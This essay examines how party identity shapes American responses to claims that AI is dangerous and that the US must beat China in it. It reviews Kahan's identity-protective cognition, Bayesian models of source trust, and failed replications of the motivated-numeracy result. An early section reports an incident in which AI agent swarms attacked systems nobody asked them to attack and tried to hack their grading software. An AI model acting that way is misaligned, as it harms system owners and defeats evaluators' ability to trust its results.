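# How party identity shapes public responses to claims that AI is dangerous and that the country must lead in it

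## What are the two claims about AI, and why might people judge them by group loyalty?

Public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States now centers on two claims. The danger claim is that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and needs restraint. The race claim is that the country must lead in AI for its security or prosperity, so slowing down is itself dangerous. The assumed rival is nearly always China. Hardly anyone can check either claim themselves, because they would have to know how AI systems behave inside a handful of companies and what Chinese laboratories and ministries intend. Most people therefore have to rely on what others tell them.

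Social scientists have studied that predicament for decades on other subjects. On climate change, gun control and nuclear waste, Americans' answers to questions of fact tend to follow their politics. Answers about AI may or may not follow the same pattern. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans. This difference of roughly 25 percentage points between the two parties' supporters is a *party gap*. The poll figures alone don't show why the gap exists.

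### The two claims at their strongest

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and progress of that kind could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the result. The second was an incident in which a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the rival company OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm behaving the same way might take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines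 and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The danger claim in this form assumes only that AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that a bad enough failure is hard to undo. The machines need not hate people. Amodei asks for outside evaluators inside each company and common limits among companies in democracies, followed by talks with authoritarian governments. He insists that pacing AI development does not mean halting it.

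President Donald Trump answered the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat. In December, the commentator Bill O'Reilly described Trump as believing that China would weaponize AI and dominate the world (*Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

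Trump's slogan doesn't include the reasoning behind it, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Leadership in AI brings military and economic power that a country in second place can't easily offset. China is also building the technology and won't stop just because Americans do. If one side slows down, most of the danger therefore remains and the other side gains the advantage. Trump also said that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

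### Why both can be true

The danger claim is that AI could go catastrophically wrong. The race claim is that if the country slows down and its rivals don't, the rivals will get ahead, which would be very bad. A person can accept both without contradiction, although people often hear them as opposite sides of one question.

A little arithmetic shows where the real disagreement lies. Suppose a country is deciding whether to slow down. Let *p* be the amount by which slowing cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *C* how bad the catastrophe would be. Let *q* be the amount by which slowing raises the probability that a rival takes the lead, and *L* how bad that would be. On these two considerations alone, slowing is the better choice when

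*p* × *C* > *q* × *L*.

The danger claim is about how much slowing AI would reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe, and the race claim is about how much slowing would increase the expected harm from losing the lead. Both amounts can be large, so someone who takes both claims seriously has a hard decision. For example, using invented numbers, if slowing cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead by 20, slowing is worth it only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as losing the lead.

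Much of the public disagreement is about how much slowing AI development would reduce the danger, and how much of its lead the United States would lose by doing so. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, wants the United States and China to slow down together, which would limit that loss. Amodei likewise says that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Trump's remark that winning helps with the risks bears instead on how much slowing down would reduce the danger. If leading makes a country safer, slowing down may reduce the danger very little, or even increase it.

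Both claims also depend on AI becoming very powerful. A weak technology would not cause a catastrophe, and leading in it would bring a country little benefit. So someone who becomes convinced that AI will be powerful has some reason to move towards both claims. If the public instead splits into one camp that accepts only the claim about danger and another that accepts only the claim about leading, the logic of the claims doesn't explain the split.

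A person can hold any of four combinations:

| Could AI be catastrophic? | Must the country lead? | In ordinary words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | It is dangerous, so our side must have it first |
| Yes | No | It is dangerous, so everybody should slow down |
| No | Yes | The warnings are overblown, and China won't wait |
| No | No | It is one more technology, neither a menace nor a prize |

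Amodei belongs in the top row. In January 2026, Semafor summarised an earlier essay of his as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He made both points again in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects a stop to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and in the same paragraph calls for slowing down enough to steer safely. Johnson's position is similar. He wants guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away" and also wants to stay ahead of China, but he did not call for a slowdown. People who hold both beliefs can therefore disagree about how fast AI development should go.

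Coxon is the clearest example of the second row, because he thinks racing China could be just as dangerous as the companies' race with one another. Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher in Utah, also rejected the race argument, telling the Associated Press that she could not see why Americans have to do something just because China is doing it.

Trump's position in September fits the third row. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he called the industry's warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. By 19 November, his position was harder to classify. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he told a summit in Shenzhen that AI is almost completely good but has some bad elements that need careful management. He still opposed international rules. The bottom row gets little coverage,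 perhaps because it makes a dull news story. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, comes close to half of it. She worries that AI will make people lazy, but the speed doesn't bother her.

### How goals affect reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) set out the standard account of how wishes influence reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

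Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any one conclusion more attractive, for instance by telling people they will have to justify their judgment to others. These people usually think harder and show less of several familiar biases. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, the instruction helped only when people received it before they saw the evidence. Trying harder also doesn't help people who don't know a better way to reason. A city councillor is reasoning under an accuracy goal if she reads the case on both sides of an AI rule before voting because she knows she must defend her vote in public.

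People with directional goals search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and combine them into new arguments. They don't notice that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and strong contrary evidence often forces them to accept a conclusion they don't want.

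Kunda counts the pursuit of accuracy as one kind of motivation, but later writers mostly use *motivated reasoning* to mean weighing evidence under the influence of some other goal. The narrower sense is more convenient here. It includes cases unrelated to party, such as an investor in a chip company who easily recalls failed predictions of disaster and forgets the ones that came true.

*Identity-protective cognition* is motivated reasoning that aims to protect a person's standing in a group whose members share a position. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes it as selectively crediting or dismissing evidence to match the beliefs that prevail in one's group. A Republican might look for flaws in a report on runaway AI agents because her friends treat such reports as Democratic scaremongering, and a Democrat might dismiss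 evidence of Chinese progress in AI because his friends consider it a Trump talking point.

For the group to have this effect, its members need to know what the group thinks. A *party cue* is information about where a party or its leaders stand on a question. The headline "Trump opposes AI slowdown" is a party cue even for someone who doesn't read his reasons. A *frame* is a way of presenting a question that stresses some considerations over others. For example, one story might present an AI safety bill as protection against systems that escape control, while another might present the same bill as an advantage for China.

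*Expressive responding*, which means giving a survey answer to show loyalty, whatever one believes, also complicates polling. A Democrat who privately thinks the pace of AI development is reasonable might still tell a pollster it is "too fast" because Trump has come out against slowing down. Her answer would widen the party gap in the poll without any change in her belief.

### Why loyalty might pay better than accuracy

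Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, gave the best-known reason to expect identity-protective cognition in ordinary people. In *Why we are poles apart on climate change* (2012), he uses the example of a barber in a small South Carolina town. Kahan writes that if the barber urges his customers to sign a petition for action on climate change, the petition will not change the climate, but he will lose his job, as the local congressman Bob Inglis lost his after proposing such action.

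Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, makes a general argument that also applies to AI. One citizen's vote, purchases and conversation are too small to change what Anthropic builds or what Congress passes, so a mistaken opinion about AI does her no more harm than a correct one. But if opinions on AI have come to mark which side a person is on, the wrong one can make her look stupid or untrustworthy to the people she depends on. Habits of thought that steer her towards her group's view will then leave her better off, whether or not the group is right. Kahan takes this motive to be unconscious and expects it in liberals as much as in conservatives. He also expects careful thinkers to be, if anything, better at this kind of reasoning than careless ones, a prediction that he and others later tested in experiments.

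Judging claims by group loyalty can make sense for each person. But if all citizens do it, the country fails to settle on the best evidence about a danger or a rival that affects them all. *The Tragedy of the Risk-Perception Commons*, by Kahan and colleagues, is named after the common pasture that is overgrazed even though each herder acts sensibly.

Kahan's barber example explains why someone might guard what he says, but not why he would change what he believes. The barber gets into trouble for circulating a petition, and he could avoid that by keeping quiet while believing whatever the evidence supports. If he only pretended, the result would be expressive responding, and his private belief would stay the same. Kahan's argument therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that sincere belief is easier to keep up than years of pretence. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show it.

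The argument also applies only where a position already signals loyalty to a group. Kahan himself says that groups with different values usually converge on the evidence, as they have on the harmlessness of mobile-phone radiation, because no one's standing depends on the answer. By the autumn of 2026, positions on AI seem not to have fully become signals of party loyalty. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten thought neither was. The argument by itself gives no reason to expect a party gap outside the United States, where parties may not have taken opposite sides on AI.

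### What a party gap may reflect

The Democrats and Republicans who disagree about whether AI is moving too fast may differ in values. In the terms of the inequality above, they could agree on the facts, *p* and *q*, and still put different weights on *C* and *L*. Some of them surely do, since Republicans in the same poll were more likely to call economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important, and Democrats were more likely to say the same of limiting environmental harm. Kahan finds such conflicts unsurprising, because differences in values are what make people liberal or conservative. He is puzzled by disagreement about facts. Judging that AI is moving "too fast" involves both facts and values, because it depends on what AI is likely to do and on how much one minds.

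Or they may trust different sources. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, said that Amodei's call looked like "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies seek rules that keep newcomers out. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. A Republican who believes Sacks is right about Amodei's motives has good reason to discount the warning, whether or not accepting it would lose her friends.

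The remaining possibility is that people are protecting their identity. This is the only explanation in which the penalty for disagreeing with their own side influences their judgment. It is also the hardest explanation to show, though it is the easiest to allege. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s weakened the case for motivational explanations by pointing out that people might reach convenient conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. A Republican who doubts Amodei, or a Democrat who doubts Trump, could give the same reply.

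The AP-NORC figures fit all of these explanations. The pollsters questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, according to IBTimes UK, almost two weeks after Trump had spoken against a slowdown. Some Republicans may have been following his cue, while others may already have cared more about China or distrusted the companies. To separate the effects of values, trust and identity, researchers have to vary one while holding the others constant. The following chapters largely examine how far they have succeeded.

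## How does identity-protective reasoning work, and what is the evidence for it?

Identity-protective cognition can begin only when people treat the answer to a factual question as a sign of which group someone belongs to. Most questions are never treated this way. For example, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

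When an answer becomes a sign of group membership, a person has to find out which answer her group gives, but she doesn't need to understand the evidence to do that. Most people pick it up from those they spend time with.

Then she comes across evidence, like the Republican reading a report on runaway AI agents. If the report had said that the agents stayed under control when researchers tested them, she would have glanced at it and believed it. Instead, she asks who paid for the test, how many times the researchers ran it, and whether the conditions resembled real use. These are good questions, but she is biased because she asks them only when she dislikes the finding.

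She can judge experts in the same lopsided way. She decides that the computer scientist who wrote the report isn't much of an authority, although the same credentials would have impressed her if the report had been reassuring.

A partisan may also remember selectively, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the older experiments that Kunda reviewed. Kahan's best-known studies are about how people trust experts and scrutinize data.

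### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

The idea that people fear the dangers that suit their group predates Kahan's work. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that societies tend to blame misfortunes such as sickness and famine on people who break the rules, and that fear of such misfortunes helps keep the rules in force. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this *cultural theory of risk* to American disputes over air pollution and nuclear power.

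Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the degree to which the collective controls its members' lives, and "grid" is the degree to which rank and fixed roles do. Egalitarians, who are high on group and low on grid, readily believe that industry is leading to environmental disaster, because that belief justifies restraining the commerce they blame for inequality. People who prize individual freedom or established authority resist the same warnings, because accepting them would mean restricting private business and embarrassing the people in charge.

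Critics pointed out that Douglas and Wildavsky explained a person's beliefs by what a way of life needs in order to survive, but didn't show how those needs would shape what individuals believe. Others thought the theory circular, or noted that worldviews explained only a modest part of the variation in people's answers to surveys about risk.

Kahan, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others tried to fill the gap with *cultural cognition*. They kept Douglas's two dimensions and used questionnaires to measure how hierarchical or egalitarian, and how individualist or communitarian, people were. But they replaced the needs of a way of life with the individual's own stake in getting on with the people around him. Ordinary psychological habits, such as trusting people who seem to share one's values, then link values to beliefs about danger. Douglas was not persuaded that the two approaches could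 be combined. She also objected that Kahan's idea of values followed American political disputes too closely, which is a reason for caution about applying the results elsewhere.

The theory groups people by cultural worldview rather than by party. Kahan and colleagues note that hierarchical individualists lean Republican and egalitarian communitarians lean Democratic, but that people with strong worldviews of either kind are often not very partisan. They used party and ideology in their 2017 paper so that other researchers could compare results, and they report that the same pattern was stronger when they used worldviews. A party gap on AI is therefore only a rough measure of the divisions the theory describes.

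### The theory as a formula

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the theory more exact:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how likely she thinks it is afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

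Suppose two people assess the claim that AI agents will cause a major accident within five years. One gives it odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability), and the other gives it 4 to 1 (80%). Both then read a report that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying their odds by 4 brings the first person to 1 to 1 (50%) and the second to 16 to 1 (about 94%). They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction, and with enough further evidence of this kind both would end up nearly certain that the claim is true.

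In identity-protective reasoning, the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence depends on whether the conclusion suits her group. The Republican who finds reasons to dismiss the report gives it a ratio close to 1, so her estimate stays at about 20%. She would have given full weight to a report of the same quality that pointed the other way.

Identity-protective reasoning can drive people apart even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose there are six equally strong reports, three supporting the claim and three opposing it. Each supporting report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each opposing report a ratio of 1/3. A fair reader multiplies the ratios, gets 1, and ends where he began. Two partisans on opposite sides both start at even odds, but each gives full weight to the reports that suit his side and a ratio of 1 to the rest. After reading the same six reports, one puts the odds that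 the claim is true at 27 to 1 and the other at 1 to 27, or probabilities of about 96% and 4%.

Like identity protection, confirmation bias breaks the rule by leading people to give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, whatever their group thinks. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because most partisans already believe what their side believes.

The formula also suggests an experiment in which researchers hold the quality of a piece of evidence fixed, reverse its conclusion, and see whether people judge it differently. If they do, the conclusion has affected the likelihood ratio. That doesn't prove that loyalty was the cause, since a person may have honest grounds for doubting a source that reports something she thinks is false.

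### Who counts as an expert?

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman used this method to study trust in scientists. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2010; journal version 2011), they asked a large, nationally representative sample of American adults whether particular scientists were experts in their fields. The scientists had elite credentials, and the researchers varied the position each one took on a disputed risk.

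People were substantially more likely to call the scientist an expert when his position was the one associated with their cultural values. His credentials were the same in either case, so the participants must have been judging his expertise by his conclusion. Someone who does this can't learn much from experts, because she won't recognize a scientist as an expert if he tells her she is wrong.

In a related survey, the researchers asked people what most experts believed about risks including climate change, nuclear waste disposal and the private possession of handguns. Members of different cultural groups gave significantly different answers. The researchers compared these answers with US National Academy of Sciences reports on the expert consensus and found that no group consistently matched the reports.

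Unequal trust in individual scientists could produce this result. Suppose a person hears from 20 scientists, of whom 16 say that a technology is dangerous and 4 say that it is safe. Her group thinks it is safe, and she trusts every scientist who agrees with her group but only a quarter of the others. She will count 4 experts on each side. A member of the opposing group who does the same will count 16 experts who say it is dangerous and 1 who says it is safe. The first person will sincerely say that the experts are divided, while the second will say that almost every serious scientist thinks the technology is dangerous.

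It seems to follow that telling the public what most scientists think should only push the groups further apart. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replies that this prediction has largely failed. He is a Cambridge psychologist who was defending his own research on messages about scientific consensus against Kahan's criticism, so he is not a neutral judge. But his reply and the experiment could both be right, because people may rate a single unfamiliar scientist as less credible for disagreeing with their group and still shift their views a little when they hear that nearly all scientists agree.

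### Does knowing more science help?

The most natural explanation for public disagreement about a technical risk is that people don't understand the science. If that is right, people who know more should worry more about climate change and disagree less with one another.

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this by comparing concern about climate change with scientific knowledge and technical reasoning skill in a nationally representative sample of Americans. The people with the highest scores were more divided along cultural lines than those with lower scores, and they were not the most concerned about climate change.

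Kahan said in the Science News article *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy* that the divide grows as ordinary people become better able to understand science. The political scientist Arthur Lupia suggested in the same article that this might happen because some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to come up with counterarguments.

The survey result is evidence against the view that ignorance is the whole problem, but it is weaker evidence for identity protection. The researchers measured how much science people knew but could not assign that knowledge to them, and people who know a lot of science differ from others in many ways. They may follow politics more closely and so have a better idea of what their side thinks. They may also have spent years reading different newspapers, so that each side is reasoning correctly from different information.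 To rule this out, researchers have to give everyone the same evidence, with one correct interpretation.

### The skin-cream problem

Kahan, Peters, Erica Dawson and Slovic did this in the 2017 paper. They gave a problem to 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in April and May 2013. Each person saw one of four versions. In two of them, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes by giving it to one group of patients and not to another, and had counted after two weeks how many in each group were better or worse. One version had these results:

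| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

Most people notice the 223 first. It is much bigger than the 75 next to it, so most of the people who used the cream got better. It is also much bigger than the 107 below it, so more people got better with the cream than without it. Both comparisons are correct, and both make the cream seem to work.

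The cream doesn't work. People who used it were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 (about 75%) got better, compared with 107 (about 84%) of the 128 who didn't.

Comparing 223 with 75 is misleading because it leaves out the patients who did not use the cream. Many rashes clear up by themselves, so a high recovery rate among users cannot show whether the cream works without the rate among non-users for comparison. Comparing 223 with 107 includes both groups but ignores that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without. The researchers chose the numbers so that either shortcut would give the wrong answer.

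The other skin-cream version kept the four numbers in place but swapped the headings "better" and "worse". The shortcuts then suggest that the cream does harm, when the correct answer is that it helps.

Across all four versions of the experiment, 59% of participants answered wrongly, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers also measured *numeracy*, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of stopping to use it, with a nine-question test on which the average score was 3.7. Only 48% of the more numerate half of the sample solved the skin-cream problem, compared with 75% of roughly the top tenth, who got at least seven of the nine questions right. At each level of numeracy, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well on the skin-cream problem, as one would expect for a question that isn't political.

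### The same numbers as gun-control data

In the remaining two versions, the table was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows showed cities with and without a ban, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up over the following year. In one version, the 223 is the number of cities with a ban where crime fell. A quick look suggests that bans reduce crime, which suits most liberal Democrats. The correct answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, which suits most conservative Republicans. The other version swaps the column headings, so the quick answer suits most conservative Republicans and the correct answer suits most liberal Democrats.

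The arithmetic is the same as in the skin-cream problem, so anyone who can solve that problem can solve this one. Yet among people in the top tenth for numeracy, the share who answered correctly fell from 75% to 57%. People were also now more likely to find the right answer when it was one their political side would like.

If people disagree because they can't follow the evidence, this political difference should shrink as numeracy rises. Kahan and colleagues expected it to grow. They reasoned that a person who wants to protect his identity looks quickly at the table. If what he sees suits his side, he stops there and gives the wrong answer, however good he is with numbers. If what he sees is unwelcome, he has a reason to look again, but only people with good numeracy will then find the mistake in the quick reading and reach the correct answer, which suits their side. Numeracy should therefore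 help people only when the correct answer is the one they want.

The researchers estimated from a statistical model how much better a person with high numeracy (seven answers right) would do than a person with low numeracy (three right) and the same politics. The figures are in percentage points, with the margin of error in brackets:

| | When the correct answer suits their side | When it doesn't |
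| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Numeracy helped both sides a good deal when the correct answer was welcome, but the estimated benefit when it was unwelcome was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

As a result, the more numerate partisans were further apart. Among people with low numeracy, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it favoured the other side. Among people with high numeracy, the difference was 45 points.

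Expressive responding, in which participants ignore the table and tick their party's answer out of loyalty, may explain part of the result, but at least some people were working through the numbers. Ticking the party's answer takes no arithmetic, so if everyone had done this, people with low numeracy would have scored as well as anyone else when their party's answer was correct, but they did clearly worse.

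### How much weight the gun result can bear

The experiment is good evidence that people judge the same numbers differently when the topic is political. The skin-cream versions serve as a check because they show that participants from the two parties didn't differ in their ability to read a table.

The evidence that numeracy widens the gap is weaker. The gap grew by 20 points, from 25 to 45, but the margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. One reason for the wide margin is that few people scored highly. Only about 110 people, a tenth of the 1,111, were in this group, and dividing them among four versions and two political camps leaves about 14 in each. The statistical model also uses everyone else's answers, which makes the estimates more stable but partly dependent on the model being right.

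To the researchers' surprise, people found the correct answer far more often when it was that the ban increased crime, by about 26 percentage points for someone with average politics and average numeracy. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views already expected such bans to fail. This explanation is sensible, but it complicates their main argument, because if expectations alone can shift answers by 26 points, they might also account for some of the gap between the parties. Republicans were probably more likely than Democrats to expect the ban to fail, and people may look harder for mistakes in a result that surprises them, whether or not their friends would mind. The researchers grouped people by politics and not by what they already believed about gun bans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expectations from the effect of party identity.

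### The claim that made the theory famous

The climate survey and the gun experiment support the best-known claim of Kahan's theory, that people who are better at reasoning become more polarised on politically charged facts. Other researchers dispute this claim because some attempts to repeat the numeracy result have failed and differences in prior belief might produce the same pattern.

The study by Kahan and colleagues attracted so much attention because it contradicts the view, held by many psychologists, that partisan reasoning is a kind of mental laziness that people could overcome by slowing down and thinking. Kahan and colleagues argue that careful thought can serve a partisan purpose just as well as careless thought can. They also refuse to call the result irrational, because, as with Kahan's barber, a numerate citizen has more to gain from agreeing with her friends than from being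 right about gun bans. She will also be a more skilful advocate for her side than a less numerate person would be.

Kahan and colleagues doubt two popular remedies for disputes of this kind. They think teaching the public more science and better reasoning is worth doing for its own sake, but they don't expect it to end the disputes, since the people with the most training would be the most divided. They consider it unnecessary to take technical questions away from the public and give them to independent regulators, because ordinary people handle scientific information well enough when no group's identity depends on the answer. They would rather prevent factual questions from becoming signs of group membership, and undo the association where it already exists. They also allow that some people may have a habit of mind that protects them against partisan reasoning, though they think such people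 are few and that this habit is different from skill with numbers.

The gun study didn't test these recommendations, since nobody in it was taught to reason or shown the issue without its political meaning, so its results can't show how well either approach would work. The theory also gives no general reason to withhold technical information about AI. It predicts that a clear account of how AI agents behave in tests, or of how far Chinese laboratories lag behind American ones, will bring people's views closer together as long as neither position is tied to a party. If Americans come to see "AI could escape human control" as a Democratic claim and "China is catching up" as a Republican one, the same account should persuade mainly people who already wanted to believe it.

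## Is this bias, or reasonable distrust of the source?

The main objection to the theory of identity-protective cognition is that people can divide along party lines even when they only want to be accurate. If they start with different beliefs or trust different sources, they can reason properly about the same evidence and still end up further apart.

### How two fair readers can drift apart

In an invented example, the head of an AI laboratory warns that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Two people who hear him had both put the probability of the danger at 30%. They also agree about how lab heads behave. An honest one would give this warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A self-interested one, who wants attention or rules that hamper his competitors, would give it with probability 0.6 either way, so his warning is not evidence for or against the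 danger.

The readers disagree only about the man. One gives a probability of 0.9 to his being honest, and the other gives 0.2. For the trusting reader, the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78,

and if the danger isn't real it is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The likelihood ratio is 0.78 ÷ 0.24, or 3.25. This raises her prior odds of 3 to 7 to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 58%. For the distrustful reader, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.64 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.23, and a probability of about 35%.

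Two people who start with the same estimate of how dangerous AI is can end up more than 20 points apart after hearing the same warning if one trusts the speaker more. This can happen even if both move towards believing in the danger and neither cares what their friends would think. If Democrats mostly trust the speaker and Republicans mostly don't, a pollster will find a party gap and may well attribute it to tribal loyalty.

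With slightly different assumptions, the two readers even move in opposite directions. Suppose the distrustful reader thinks self-interested lab heads talk about catastrophe mainly to distract from a disappointing product, so they warn with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't. The warning then lowers his estimate from 30% to about 29%.

Similar arithmetic applies to the experiment in which people were more willing to call a scientist an expert when he took their group's side. What someone concludes is evidence about how good a judge he is, so it can be reasonable to judge him by it. Suppose two people both give the lab head an even chance of being honest, but one thinks the danger 30% likely and the other thinks it 80% likely. After he gives his warning, the doubter should put the chance that he is honest at about 39%, and the believer should put it at about 53%.

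In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016), Kahan concedes that Bayes' rule doesn't forbid a person from weighing new evidence by what she already believes, because the rule covers only how to use a likelihood ratio, not where to get one. He objects that someone who does this will never correct a mistake, however much good evidence she sees. That is true if she gives unwelcome evidence a ratio of 1 or less, but the distrustful reader, whose ratio is 1.23, can still learn, though slowly. Warnings from six unconnected lab heads, each of whom he trusts as little as this one, would together move him slightly further than one warning moved the trusting reader.

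### Why the usual experiments can't tell the two apart

Kahan himself shows how easily an experiment can mislead. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study supporting the claim that humans are the main cause of global warming. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that it should triple the odds they give the claim. One Republican is so sure the claim is false that her estimate rises only from 1% to 3%, while one Democrat goes from 33% to 60% and changes sides. The other two Republicans don't move because they had already read the study and taken it into account. The number of Democrats who think the claim is probably true rises from two to three, while the number of Republicans stays at one, so the party gap doubles although nobody was biased.

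Researchers try to avoid this by holding the evidence fixed and changing something else. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two most common ways of doing it. One is *outcome switching*, in which researchers reverse a study's conclusion but keep its methods the same. The other is the *party cue* experiment, in which everyone reads the same information but researchers vary which party endorses it.

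Both designs rest on the assumption that the switch affects people's reasoning only by changing what they want to believe. Tappin and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails. An honest reader may doubt a reversed conclusion because it clashes with what she already believed. A person who thinks her party usually backs good policies can reasonably treat its endorsement as evidence that a policy is good. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same problem with climate change research in 2019, noting that people who reason toward a conclusion they prefer can produce the same data as people who are trying to be accurate but hold different beliefs or trust different sources.

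Kahan prefers experiments that change a person's stake in the evidence while keeping the evidence the same. In one, people watched a film of protesters who had allegedly harassed passers-by. Half believed the protesters opposed abortion, and half believed they were gay-rights advocates. People with the same cultural outlook disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at pedestrians, depending on which protest they thought it was. This is better evidence of bias than a change of opinion, since everyone saw the same footage. But viewers' beliefs about the protest also change what they expect to see, and people use expectations to make sense of a confusing scene.

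His study of geoengineering (technical schemes for cooling the planet) comes closer to isolating a motive. People who favoured free markets rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, which might make limits on industry unnecessary. Their earlier beliefs about the climate were the same, so favouring what they already believed can't explain the shift. Distrust might explain some of it, though. Someone who suspects that climate scientists exaggerate because they want to regulate business has less reason for suspicion when the proposed remedy isn't regulation.

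### The numeracy result in other hands

Kahan's claim that partisans who are good with numbers are more biased than those who aren't has not replicated well. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), an early failed replication, found that people in general engaged in motivated reasoning, but that more numerate people did so no more than others.

Kahan objected in an email exchange published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a statistics blog post. He pointed out that the new study had far fewer participants and too little variety in their politics and numeracy to test his result. Sloman agreed that the sample was "wildly smaller" and had too few conservatives, though he and Ballarini had tried to make up for its size by giving each person more problems. Ballarini accepted that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman first seemed to agree but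 then stood by the claim. Kahan's argument was stronger, because such a small, one-sided study could easily miss the effect.

Kahan also objected more broadly to the online workers whom many psychologists recruit as participants. These workers lean left, and he doubted that the conservatives among them were much like other conservatives. On this view, a study needs a sample of ordinary Americans. Kahan's team also reported its own replication, which used a large online sample and found results similar to the original.

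Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, set out to meet the objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that NORC selects at random to represent the American population. They checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough, and they published their analysis plan in advance. Participants saw the table from the gun experiment with the same numbers, but the policy was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

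More numerate people read the table more accurately, and numeracy helped as much when the correct answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome (the estimates were 0.110 and 0.111 on the researchers' scale). Among people who got the gun-control table, the pattern tended in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The less numerate half did 19 points better when the right answer suited their side, while the more numerate half did only 2 points better, a difference that could easily be chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like Kahan's, and that result was also not statistically significant.

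Among earlier attempts by independent teams to replicate the effect, Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. That count is debatable, because they place *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) among the mixed results, while a note in the philosophical article *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it with the studies that didn't find the effect. Lind and colleagues, who gave Swedes a version about immigration and crime, found that numeracy protected people against bias. The original effect may still exist for some topics or at some times. But the 2023 American study is larger than Kahan's and meets his conditions, so there is no longer good reason to think that clever partisans are generally the most biased ones.

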